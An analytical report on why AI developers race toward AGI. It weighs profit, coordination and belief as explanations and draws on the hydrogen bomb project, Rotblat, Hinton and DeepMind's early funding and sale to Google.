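# Ideology, Status and Belief in AGI as Causes of AI Races

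## Three explanations of AI races and how to test for motives

An AI race is a contest in which developers or states go faster or take more risk than they otherwise would because they want to be ahead of rivals. The main contestants of the 2020s are frontier labs, the organisations that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They are supported by governments, above all those of the United States and China. The labs' usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. Some labs expect superintelligence to follow, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual field. Most writers explain the race by the search for profit, or by a competition that no lab can leave on its own. A less developed explanation is that the race is driven by what the people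 involved believe, admire and want apart from money.

The founding of OpenAI shows why anyone would look for another explanation. In 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Galef's *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (2015) reports that he also told a conference audience that year that AI would most likely "lead to the end of the world", though there would be "great companies" in the meantime. According to *Superintelligence FAQ*, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" and gave $10 million for research on the danger. In December 2015 the two became co-chairs of OpenAI, a new laboratory meant to advance the technology they feared.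 OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", with $1 billion in pledges from Altman, Musk and other donors.

People quickly noticed the oddity. Six days later, in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander told a parable about a world whose elites are so afraid of one country monopolising atomic weapons that they post bomb-building instructions to every household. Within a week, the households have blown up both hemispheres. Alexander was criticising OpenAI's plan to share its work widely, but the broader puzzle is why people with such fears would build AI at all.

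AGI has no agreed definition, and the differences between definitions bear on motive. OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which an AGI acts autonomously over long periods and is at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly used a financial definition, AI that can create $100 billion in profits, which the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, cites as plain commercial logic. Someone racing toward that profit figure may act the same way as someone racing to match human intelligence, but with a different motive.

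The definition of "race" also includes a motive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count an actor as racing to AGI only if the wish to get there before others mainly drives its decisions about frontier AI. By that standard, in 2025 they did not think a race to AGI was under way. The looser definition requires only that rivalry make a developer faster or less careful. Under either definition, an observer needs to know why people are hurrying to tell a race from ordinary fast progress.

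### The profit account

The profit account attributes AI races to the search for returns on capital. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) argued that the arc of any emerging technology "bends toward money". In his view, a handful of companies compete for market share and investors' cash, and they will behave differently only when regulation changes what is profitable. His example is Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for slower AI development. Karpf thinks Amodei was sincere but "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market.

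The sums involved make this easy to believe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that human-level AI has a net present value on the order of $10 quadrillion. A company that gives itself one chance in a thousand of capturing that value could justify spending $10 trillion. Competition would leave much of the gain with customers, so no company would capture all of it, but even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the same chance is worth $100 billion. This calculation leaves out harm to outsiders unless a court, a regulator or a customer makes the company count it. Much of the expected return would come out of wages. Garrison Lovely's book *Obsolete*, which Jacobin reviewed in *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), treats the race as a problem of political economy, in which companies say openly that they want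 to do away with human labour.

Supporters of the profit account can explain talk about AGI as serving a commercial purpose. The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that the promise of imminent AGI has a "market-preserving function" because it keeps investment flowing into the data and computing power that a few large companies already control. The institute also doubted that the models of the time were leading anywhere near AGI, and those doubts are now out of date. Its argument about investment still holds, since an accurate forecast can attract investors just as well as a false one.

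Companies seeking profit may still have reason to be cautious. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that customers, or the fear of costly regulation, may make safe AI profitable, and attributes the problem to fierce competition, which distorts companies' calculation of whether safety is profitable. The early years are harder to explain by profit, since in 2015 OpenAI's donors were pledging money to an organisation that promised them no return.

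### The coordination account

According to the coordination account, each party does best by racing, though all would prefer that everyone slowed down. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) quotes Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, on the practical conclusion that "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Gao had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

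The prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in game theory, formalizes this. In the version below, two labs each choose whether to hold back or race, and a higher number is better for the lab that gets it. The numbers come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who set up the game to argue against people who find it convincing.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
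| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If Lab B holds back, Lab A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better for Lab A whatever Lab B does, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. Lab B faces the same payoffs, so both labs race and get 2 each, when both could have had 3. An unenforced promise does not help, because if Lab B believes that Lab A will hold back, Lab B still does better by racing. The result depends only on how each lab ranks the outcomes. Racing alone is best, followed by mutual restraint, mutual racing and holding back alone, so changing the 4 to a 40 would not change the result.

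*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same logic applied to safety spending instead of speed. Every company invests less in safety than it would prefer, yet the companies' relative positions barely change. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a worse case, a "suicide region" in which players race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. This happens whenever coming second looks even worse than coming first. For example, a state will race if it values winning at −10, after counting the risk of ruin, and losing at −20. Voluntary pauses are unlikely to work in this model because they don't change the payoffs.

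Some of what the labs do fits the dilemma explanation. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab would change who leads the field without producing the deliberation that the moment requires (Quartz, 2026). A credible slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to check on the others. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) then proposed three steps. Anthropic committed on its own to only one, giving outside evaluators employee-like access. The other two, common limits among companies in democracies and an agreement with authoritarian governments, depend on others. A lab caught in the dilemma would behave this way, but as Karpf points out, so would a lab that wanted its competitors under rules that suit it.

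Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that the game takes the rival's choice as given. Racing might be warranted if the rival were certain to race, but a side that races makes its rival more likely to do so, while deterrence or offers of cooperation can make it less likely. They also think that advocates of racing overestimate the benefits of winning and underestimate the dangers, including preventive war. The payoffs in the table represent what each side believes the outcomes are worth, so the game changes if those beliefs do.

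The profit and coordination accounts overlap (Amodei himself writes of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives"), but they make different predictions about a lab with no rivals. On the profit account, it would keep building because there would still be money to make. On the coordination account, it would slow down, as its staff wanted all along. If there were rivals but no money to be made, profit-seekers would stop, while two governments that fear each other would keep going. The remedies differ too. Karpf wants government enforcement backed by large fines, and *Pacing the Frontier* calls for mechanisms for slowing down together.

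The coordination account also doesn't explain why people founded the labs. Its payoff table starts with two labs that can already race, but nobody had forced Altman and Musk to found one.

### The belief account

On the belief account, AI races come from what the people involved believe, admire and want other than money. Bengio and colleagues discuss profit and national security at more length, but they also mention self-image, the desire for power, utopian ideals and, in a few individuals, the wish to see more intelligent machines replace humanity. This report groups the motives somewhat differently, into five.

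Of the three explanations, conviction about who should build AGI bears most directly on OpenAI's founding in 2015. OpenAI's founders wrote that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading institution able to put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. For someone who believes this, the danger is a reason to build AGI themselves, which resolves the apparent contradiction in OpenAI's founding. But if two developers each trust themselves and distrust the other, both will hurry.

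*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists extending knowledge among the reasons work on AGI continues, along with "Gabor's law", the maxim that people end up building whatever is technically possible. Scientific curiosity can lead someone to work on AGI, but it does not by itself require beating anyone, because two people can both know a result.

Status is rank in the eyes of others, so one party's gain is another's loss, and no outcome of a contest for it satisfies everyone. People can also want status apart from pay. Jacobin's reviewer describes a software engineer who does not mind that Anthropic's model Claude solves the problems that stump his team, but does mind that his colleagues no longer see him as an authority. In a founder, the desire for status is easy to confuse with conviction. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* quotes a line from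 OpenAI's Charter that helps to distinguish them, in which OpenAI undertakes to consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to build safe and beneficial AGI. A founder who wants safe AGI can accept that gladly, unless they need to be the one who built it.

National pride and national security are different motives for racing. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reconstruction, advocates of an American race to AGI usually argue that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else. A state that races for that reason is acting on fear, and the coordination account explains its behavior well. Pride is the wish for one's own country to be first even if coming second would barely reduce its security. The title of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan includes the phrase "Winning the Race", which could express either motive.

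Eschatological belief is the belief that history is heading for a final transformation, in this case one that AI will bring about. Some believers hope for a world without disease or scarcity, and some welcome machines as humanity's successors. A person who expects AI to end all disease has a stronger reason to hurry than any ordinary return on investment could provide.

A motive may explain why someone enters the field, how fast they go once there, or why they do not stop. People who disagree about the causes of the race are often answering different questions among these three. Amodei says he entered AI in 2014 because he expected it to become the best way to speed up biomedical research. He names commercial incentives as something that could make the pace dangerous. On stopping, he says that refraining from building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers,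 and his company adds the argument about lone pauses. Belief, money and coordination are thus all part of the explanation for one career. A belief could lead someone to start a company that profit keeps running, change where the company's money goes, or only make the pursuit of money respectable.

In *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* (July 2026), Lovely complains that the industry has convinced itself and much of Washington that it cannot stop. If he is right, belief in the coordination account helps keep the race going, because a lab that is sure its rivals will never agree to anything has no reason to ask them.

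### Motivated reasoning

Founders' own explanations of their motives are unreliable, partly because founders may lie but more because of motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach conclusions that suit one's interests while feeling that one has followed the evidence. In the psychologist Ziva Kunda's classic 1990 account, people look for reasons that would satisfy a fair-minded listener, but what they want to be true influences how they search, including which objections they re-examine and when they stop. Bengio and colleagues, who cite Kunda, suspect that AI developers "wear blinders" so that they can see themselves as doing good.

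An engineer with a lucrative offer from a frontier lab may reason that careful people should work there because careless people will build AGI anyway. That may well be true, but it also lets the engineer justify taking the job.

This is why sincerity is weak evidence about causes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95 per cent of founders driven by conviction sincerely believe in the mission, and that a given founder is equally likely to be driven by conviction or by money. If only 20 per cent of money-driven founders were sincere, learning that a founder is sincere would raise the probability that conviction drives them from 50 to about 83 per cent. But if motivated reasoning has led 80 per cent of money-driven founders to believe sincerely, the probability would rise only to about 54 per cent. So Karpf can accept that Amodei believes every word and still hold that commercial ambition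 decides what Anthropic does.

None of this proves the profit explanation. Vanity or a desire for power may distort people's beliefs as easily as a desire for money. A belief that began as an excuse can also come to determine how a person acts.

### Five tests

A choice that gives up money, power or standing is better evidence of motive than words, but it can be hard to tell how much was given up. In late November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Such a delay looks expensive in a race, but Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei could not have counted on that rise, and one morning's share price is not enough to tell what the delay will cost. Still, it would be rash to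 call the delay a sacrifice. Karpf's remark about the share sale applies the same test to a sacrifice that Amodei chose not to make.

Private statements deserve more weight than public ones as evidence of motive, particularly where they contradict the public line or admit something embarrassing. Public mission statements can help a lab recruit. In its founding announcement, OpenAI hoped that its goal and structure would be "what matters most to the best in the field", a sensible thing for a new lab to publish when it needs scarce researchers. But private statements can also be meant to persuade, as when a founder emails a donor.

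Timing helps test for motivated reasoning, because money that nobody yet expected cannot have biased anyone's beliefs. Altman's fear of machine intelligence was on record before OpenAI existed, but so was his remark about great companies. He was therefore already thinking about business, and money people hope for can bias their beliefs as much as money they have. It also matters when the evidence was written. Amodei's account of why he entered AI in 2014 comes from a November 2026 essay, written when Anthropic was already a listed company. The research on AI's risks that he worked on in 2016 is better evidence, because he could not have revised it later to fit his account.

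Money and mission usually favor the same choice, so most choices reveal little about motive. The informative cases are those where the two conflict and somebody has to choose. Such cases can be hard to find, partly because people are good at arguing that no conflict exists. When OpenAI created a "capped-profit" arm, with limited returns for investors and employees, it justified the change by arguing that its mission required billions of dollars for computing and staff.

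The most demanding test is whether a purely profit-seeking actor would have done the same. If so, the belief may be sincere and still not explain the action. Someone who cared only about returns would hardly have pledged money to a non-profit in 2015, but a company with the same motive might well have announced a six-week delay in November 2026, when public alarm about AI was high and investors apparently liked caution. The coordination account can be tested the same way, by comparing the founder with someone who has no opinions about AGI but cannot risk coming second. Belief is needed to explain only the actions that neither of these hypothetical actors would have taken.

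## Scientific curiosity: the hydrogen bomb and neural networks

The best-known statement of curiosity as a motive for dangerous work comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory while it built the atomic bomb. In April 1954 he testified at a government hearing on whether he was a security risk. The accusations against him included obstructing work on the hydrogen bomb. "When you see something that is technically sweet," he told the board, "you go ahead and do it", and you argue about what to do with it after it works. The order of events is mostly evidence against reading this as a confession that physicists built the hydrogen bomb because they found it interesting.

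### The advisers' opposition in 1949

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei, while a hydrogen bomb does so by fusing light ones. Fusion needs temperatures of hundreds of millions of degrees, so the designers planned to ignite it with an atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller championed this idea, known as the Super, from 1942.

Curiosity did matter at that early stage. According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), the physicists who met at Berkeley that summer thought the atomic bomb would be fairly simple to build and found the fusion problem harder and more interesting. None of them drew a moral line between the two weapons. By 1944, calculations suggested that the Super's fuel, a form of hydrogen called deuterium, would lose heat too fast to ignite. Adding tritium, a rarer form, would help, but tritium was extremely hard to make. Oppenheimer gave the project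 a low priority for the rest of the war, but Teller kept working on it.

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and Teller and others called for a crash programme to build the Super. Oppenheimer then chaired the General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the hearing transcript edited by Polenberg (2002), includes a private letter Oppenheimer wrote that October to another member, the Harvard president James Conant. "I am not sure the miserable thing will work," he wrote, nor that it could reach a target "except by ox cart". He worried that Congress and the military had seized on it as the way to save the country. But he also thought it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon, because "it does have to be done".

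Nine days later the General Advisory Committee (1949) sent in its report. None of the eight members present endorsed a high-priority programme. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the United States should never produce a super bomb, since it might become a weapon of genocide. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted to invite other nations to join in renouncing it. The members rejected the bomb even though they thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing it within five years.

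### Truman's order and the design that came after it

President Truman had already decided when the three officials he had asked for advice came to see him on 31 January 1950, according to Oxford University Press. "What the hell are we waiting for?" he asked. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman and an opponent of the bomb, timed the meeting at seven minutes. Truman (1950) wrote to Lilienthal the same day, directing the commission to find out whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible. In public he said only that work would continue, but in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

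Nobody had a workable design, and the existing design looked worse and worse over the next year. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) reported that as of August it was "still impossible to say" whether any such weapon was feasible or made economic sense. In November Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, warned Congress that building a single hydrogen bomb might mean making 100 to 150 fewer ordinary atomic bombs.

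Scientists were slow to join the hydrogen bomb project, even after a presidential order and the outbreak of war in Korea. John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist who had gone to Los Alamos to help, was so dismayed at the small number of theorists there that he decided to "take the work to the men" and set up a branch at Princeton. In March 1951 he tried to recruit his former student Richard Feynman, telling him he put the chance of war by September at 40 per cent or more, but Feynman declined.

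Chadwick (2026), in *The spark of the Super*, dates the solution to February 1951, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam proposed a two-stage bomb in which a first explosion would compress the fusion fuel. Teller added that radiation from the first stage could compress the fuel. Earlier designs had relied on heating it. Nuclei collide more often in denser fuel, so fusion is more likely to release energy faster than the fuel loses it. By April Teller had worked out the energy balance, and the bomb changed from an unpromising idea to a definite engineering programme.

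In June Oppenheimer hosted a meeting at Princeton to go over it. Dean testified that everyone left enthusiastic, that the bickering stopped, and that Oppenheimer was "almost thrilled". Within four days Dean had committed the commission to a new plant it had not budgeted for. The first full test took place on 1 November 1952.

Oppenheimer's remark is about this change. Later in the hearing he called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" and said the 1951 one was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". But Truman had given his order a year before anyone had such a design, so he was not moved by the elegance of the physics. Galison and Bernstein doubt that the physicists' arguments on either side were decisive, and suggest that the needs and values of Truman and his secretary of state, Dean Acheson, may have settled the matter. Curiosity explains the scientists' consent better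 than it explains Truman's order. Several people who had called the bomb evil later helped build it, and by Oppenheimer's account his committee never raised the moral question in its reports again.

There is one complication, which is Teller. A president can only order a bomb that somebody has gone on imagining, and Teller had kept at it for most of a decade while others drifted in and out. Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote in 1952 that the calculations of 1950 would have led nearly any other scientist to give up. Teller preferred to describe the design as a natural outgrowth of earlier work, which implied that a bigger effort would have found it years sooner. (Each man's version suited him: Bethe was defending the pace of the work at Los Alamos, and Teller was complaining about it.)

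Teller talked like a man driven by curiosity. He said that scientists had a duty "to explore and to explain", and that shying away from the limits of human achievement would betray Western civilisation. He also feared the Soviet Union and cared a good deal about credit. Chadwick reports that Teller refused to co-sign the hydrogen bomb patent with Ulam. Curiosity can't explain that refusal, because sharing the patent would not have reduced Teller's understanding of the bomb.

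### Curiosity or fear?

The Teller–Ulam design was elegant, but it also made the hydrogen bomb feasible, and if the Americans could build one, the Soviets presumably could too. A physicist who feared only that the Soviets would build it first would have changed his mind about the bomb in the same months as one who was drawn to the design's elegance.

Bethe is the clearest case of someone who worked on the bomb out of fear. In October 1949 he turned down Teller's invitation to join, after a long talk with a friend about what would be left of the world after a war with such weapons. He started work in the summer of 1950, when the Korean War broke out and well before the new design. He testified that he mainly hoped to prove the bomb was impossible. Once it looked possible, he felt "that we should have that first and as soon as possible". He told the board that his inner troubles had never gone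 away and that he might have done the wrong thing. The coordination account fits him well, because he would have preferred that neither country had the bomb but helped build it so that his own would not be second.

Oppenheimer's testimony combines the two motives. He said that if his committee had known what was known in 1951, it would have judged it almost hopeless to keep the bomb out of enemy hands and would have recommended going ahead "full steam". He may have been right about the Soviets. A note added to Bethe's (1954) history of the project dates the start of the Soviet programme to 1949 or earlier, but this doesn't show whether the Soviets would have refused a mutual ban.

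He also had a reason to stress the technical side. The board was considering whether he had opposed the bomb out of disloyalty, and it helped him to say that the design had been bad and then became good. To his credit, he did not rely entirely on this explanation, and told the same board that in 1949 "we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made".

Galison and Bernstein warn against relying too much on this transcript, because it makes the scientists look like two fixed camps when most of them switched sides repeatedly. Oppenheimer favoured the Super in 1944, opposed it after Hiroshima, reluctantly accepted it in 1947, opposed it in 1949 and supported it in 1951. In 1952, when the sweet design already existed, he sat on a State Department panel that tried to prevent the first test in the hope that the US and the Soviets would agree to a ban. This went against his own maxim, which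 was to leave such arguments until after the technical success.

That leaves curiosity to explain mainly the mood at Princeton. Fear can make people build a bomb, but it doesn't usually leave them thrilled. Even this evidence calls for some caution, since Dean was a friendly witness and the defence wanted to show Oppenheimer's enthusiasm. Still, the people in the room had been stuck on the problem for a year or more and had just seen how to solve it, which probably contributed to how quickly the arguing stopped.

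### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, did not stay for the technical success. He had joined the wartime atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, the project's head, remark over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Late that year it became clear that the Germans had given up on their bomb, so Rotblat asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

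Rotblat wondered why so few others did the same, and he asked some of them, before and after. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled that the reason they gave most often was "pure and simple scientific curiosity". They wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and would wait until after the test to join the debate about using the bomb. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that these scientists, who had a social conscience, were a minority, and that most were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

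Rotblat's account is about the closest thing to a survey of motives on the Manhattan Project, but it falls well short of one. He gives no counts, he wrote some forty years later, and he was explaining why he had behaved differently from his colleagues. His story of his own departure also needs care. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, his biographer Brown (2025) calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than Rotblat's version, "but no less noble". Leaving did his career no immediate harm, since James Chadwick, who led the British contingent, was keen to have his skills back in Liverpool.

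Rotblat's later career is better evidence. After Hiroshima he resolved to leave nuclear physics for medicine. By his account, Chadwick told him that he was close to election to the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and that taking a post at a London medical college would end his chances. He took the post, and the Society did not elect him until he was 86. He remained curious, and with the physician Patricia Lindop he studied radiation and ageing in a colony of 30,000 mice. Curiosity gave his colleagues a reason to stay at Los Alamos, but they would still have been curious if they had left for other work.

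### Geoffrey Hinton's explanations

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units, brought Oppenheimer's phrase into AI. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) describes a conversation at a conference between Hinton and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for warning about superintelligence. Hinton expected no real AI before 2070, and expected political systems to use it to terrorise people. Asked why he was then doing the research, Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

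As evidence of motive this is unusually good. He was talking to a critic, he waved away the respectable answers, and he seems to have been embarrassed by the one he gave. (It is worth remembering that among embarrassing motives, curiosity is one of the more flattering. He was by then on Google's payroll, and he did not say that the pay was too sweet.)

In May 2023 Hinton announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he used to answer questions about his work by paraphrasing Oppenheimer, but according to Cade Metz, who wrote the article, he no longer did so. Hinton now consoled himself with what he called "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. That excuse is better for the 2010s, when plenty of able people wanted to build neural networks, than for the 1980s, when hardly anyone did.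 If Hinton had given up in the 1980s, it might have been some time before anyone replaced him.

In March 2026 Hinton put it differently again, saying that companies look to short-term profit and researchers do not have the endgame in mind. This is consistent with what he told Bostrom. A person absorbed in making a network recognise images is not thinking about what machines will do to politics in 2070, and that is a large part of how curiosity gets people past their own fears. Bethe said much the same of wartime Los Alamos, where he and his colleagues had a hard job to do and began to think about the moral side only around the time the bomb fell on Japan. But Hinton's later version adds the owners' desire for money to the researchers' desire to solve the next problem, and the owners decide how many researchers to hire and how fast they should go.

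### From a cheap interest to an expensive one

For at least the first few decades of his career, Hinton made sacrifices that suggest he was driven by curiosity, perhaps mixed with a stubborn wish to be proved right. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, the interviewer describes neural networks as "an obscure and seemingly fruitless effort for a long while". Hinton also told *The New York Times* that he had left an American university for Canada in the 1980s because he was reluctant to take Pentagon funding. Someone who cared only about returns would have picked another field, and the coordination account doesn't explain his choice because there was no race to lose.

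The test gets much harder to apply after 2012. That year Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest with a network they had trained on two graphics cards made for video games. A few months later Google bought their three-person company for a reported $44 million. From then on the most interesting work in the field was also the best paid, so a researcher's decision to do it no longer shows whether they were motivated by curiosity or money.

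The experiments also became more expensive. An academic could once test a neural network on two graphics cards. Testing the largest networks takes the billions of dollars that OpenAI cited when it set up its capped-profit arm, and people who provide that much money generally want something in return. The physicists of 1951 also depended on a funder, in their case a government. Researchers can choose what to build out of curiosity, but at this scale they need outside funding, and their funders will have views about the schedule.

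Prominent figures such as Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, cite curiosity as a motive, but there is less evidence about ordinary AI researchers. A questionnaire would be of limited use because motivated reasoning would bias their answers. It would be more useful to know how many turn down higher pay for a more interesting problem, and how many stay in well-paid jobs after the work becomes dull.

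### Why most sciences have no race

Every science has curious people in it, botany as much as physics, but most sciences have no race. One objection is therefore that curiosity cannot explain why AI developers in particular are in such a hurry.

This seems right about the hurry, since someone who is only curious can read about a rival's result. Curiosity leads to a race only when it is combined with a wish to be first, a fear of coming second, or a funder with a deadline.

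But a race also needs researchers, and some problems interest them more than others. Truman's order was in force and the Korean War was under way both before and after the spring of 1951. Yet Wheeler struggled to find theorists in the months before it, while Dean remembered enthusiasm "right through the program" afterward. Part of the difference was surely that the bomb now looked feasible and the Soviets might build it too. But if the appeal of the problem also contributed, then an attractive problem makes a race cheaper and faster for whoever has decided to pursue one. A lab whose work bored its researchers would have to pay them more and would probably lose the ones with doubts.

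Secrecy strengthens the effect, because scientists can only read about a rival's results if the rival publishes them. Physicists in 1950 complained bitterly about classification, which meant that a scientist who wanted to know how a hydrogen bomb might work had to join the project. Frontier labs now keep many of their methods and their strongest models secret. A researcher who is curious about what those models can do, but has no interest in which company wins, still has to work for one of the competitors at whatever pace it sets.

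## DeepMind: building AGI before there was a market

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010, five years before OpenAI existed. Their mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Almost no companies were trying to build AGI at the time, and nobody was racing DeepMind, so the coordination account can't explain why the founders started. Whether the profit account can explain it depends on what they wanted and how potential investors saw the business.

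### What the founders wanted

Hassabis usually gives a scientific motive. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a conversation in the journal *Daedalus*, he says he has always been fascinated by what a computer can and can't model, and by what the answer would tell us about the nature of reality.

Hassabis's early career mostly bears this out. According to *DeepMind and Google* (Hodson, 2019), he was the second-best chess player in the world for his age at 13, and soon afterwards wrote *Theme Park*, a video game that sold 15 million copies. His own games studio did badly and he closed it in 2005. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience, studying amnesia, because he thought he needed to understand the brain before he could build AGI. Charles Matthews, who taught him the board game Go at Cambridge, remembers that Hassabis already "had a plan" at 20. The doctorate is stronger evidence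 than a friend's memory of a famous man's youth, because a programmer who mainly wanted to get rich had quicker options in 2005.

Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), adds personal ambition to his motives. According to LessWrong's review of the book, Hassabis thinks of himself as a pure scientist, but he also wants to surpass Newton and Einstein, and identifies with Ender Wiggin, the boy in a science fiction novel who decides a war between humans and aliens. The review describes a tension between these goals, because Ender, unlike a pure scientist, has to be there in person when the war is decided. Millicosm's review of the book reports that Geoffrey Hinton called Hassabis the most competitive person he had ever met.

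Legg wrote down his views in August 2009, before DeepMind existed, which makes them better evidence than later recollections. In a passage reproduced in *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, he criticised the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that thought only a single, centrally coordinated project could build AGI safely. Legg thought that relying on one project meant "almost certain failure". He wanted a parent organisation that would back several promising teams and drop those that got nowhere. It would work on safety in the background until one team made serious progress, and then concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

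That October, Legg gave a talk to about 50 people at a London college. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes the last slide, which set out what Legg called the "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. Like OpenAI's founders later, Legg had spoken publicly about the danger before he helped to start a lab. His plan shows how he could reconcile the danger with starting a lab, by reasoning that if somebody was going to build AGI, safety depended on being close to whoever built it.

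The plan also had a flaw that was easy to miss in 2009. It postponed most of the safety work until a team was making serious progress. Rivals and investors would start paying attention at the same time, so the team would be under the most pressure to hurry when Legg wanted it to be most careful.

### Finding the first investors

"Finding initial funding for this was very hard," Hassabis recalls in *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (Tremendous, 2026), a post by an angel investor who thinks the refusals were reasonable. DeepMind had no product or revenue, and later described itself as having been a "tiny start-up working in a very unfashionable area" (DeepMind, 2019).

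Hassabis therefore looked for an investor who already believed in AGI. Hodson reports that he spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak at the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to start improving themselves and soon leave humans behind. He wanted the talk so that he could get a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the event. Even there, Hassabis hesitated before saying "AGI". Thiel had told the previous year's summit that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, not that robots would rise up, since the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. Thiel invested £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised.

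Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worries about the risks of AI, invested after the first round. In a comment correcting *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that his fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with a stake of about 1 per cent.

We can't tell from Thiel's investment whether he acted on belief or for profit. He made a 5,000 per cent return, which would have turned £1.4 million into about £71 million. The investors who said no are more informative, because they wanted returns and saw roughly what Thiel saw, and most of them concluded that the money was better spent elsewhere.

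This doesn't quite prove that the founders weren't after money, since people who start companies often like long odds that investors don't. But designing games was a more obvious way for Hassabis to make money, and according to Hodson, he sketched out a business model in which DeepMind would do that to pay for its research.

### The sale to Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 but did not disclose the price. Payne (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, relays a news report of a price of $400 million, Hodson gives $600 million, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Demis Hassabis Ignored Elon Musk and Sold DeepMind to Google* (2026) gives about $650 million.

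A more important disagreement is over whether Hassabis had to sell. 24/7 Wall St. reports that DeepMind's venture investors went back on their commitments and left it short of capital. Hodson, who spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, wrote that there was "plenty of cash on hand". Both could be true if the company had enough for salaries but not for Hassabis's plan to "get a shitload of computers and solve intelligence". Venture investors want their money back within several years, and Hassabis could not promise AGI by then. Google already had the computers. *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (Axios, 2026) cites Mallaby's book for the view that Hassabis understood even then that staying in the race would depend on having a rich parent company.

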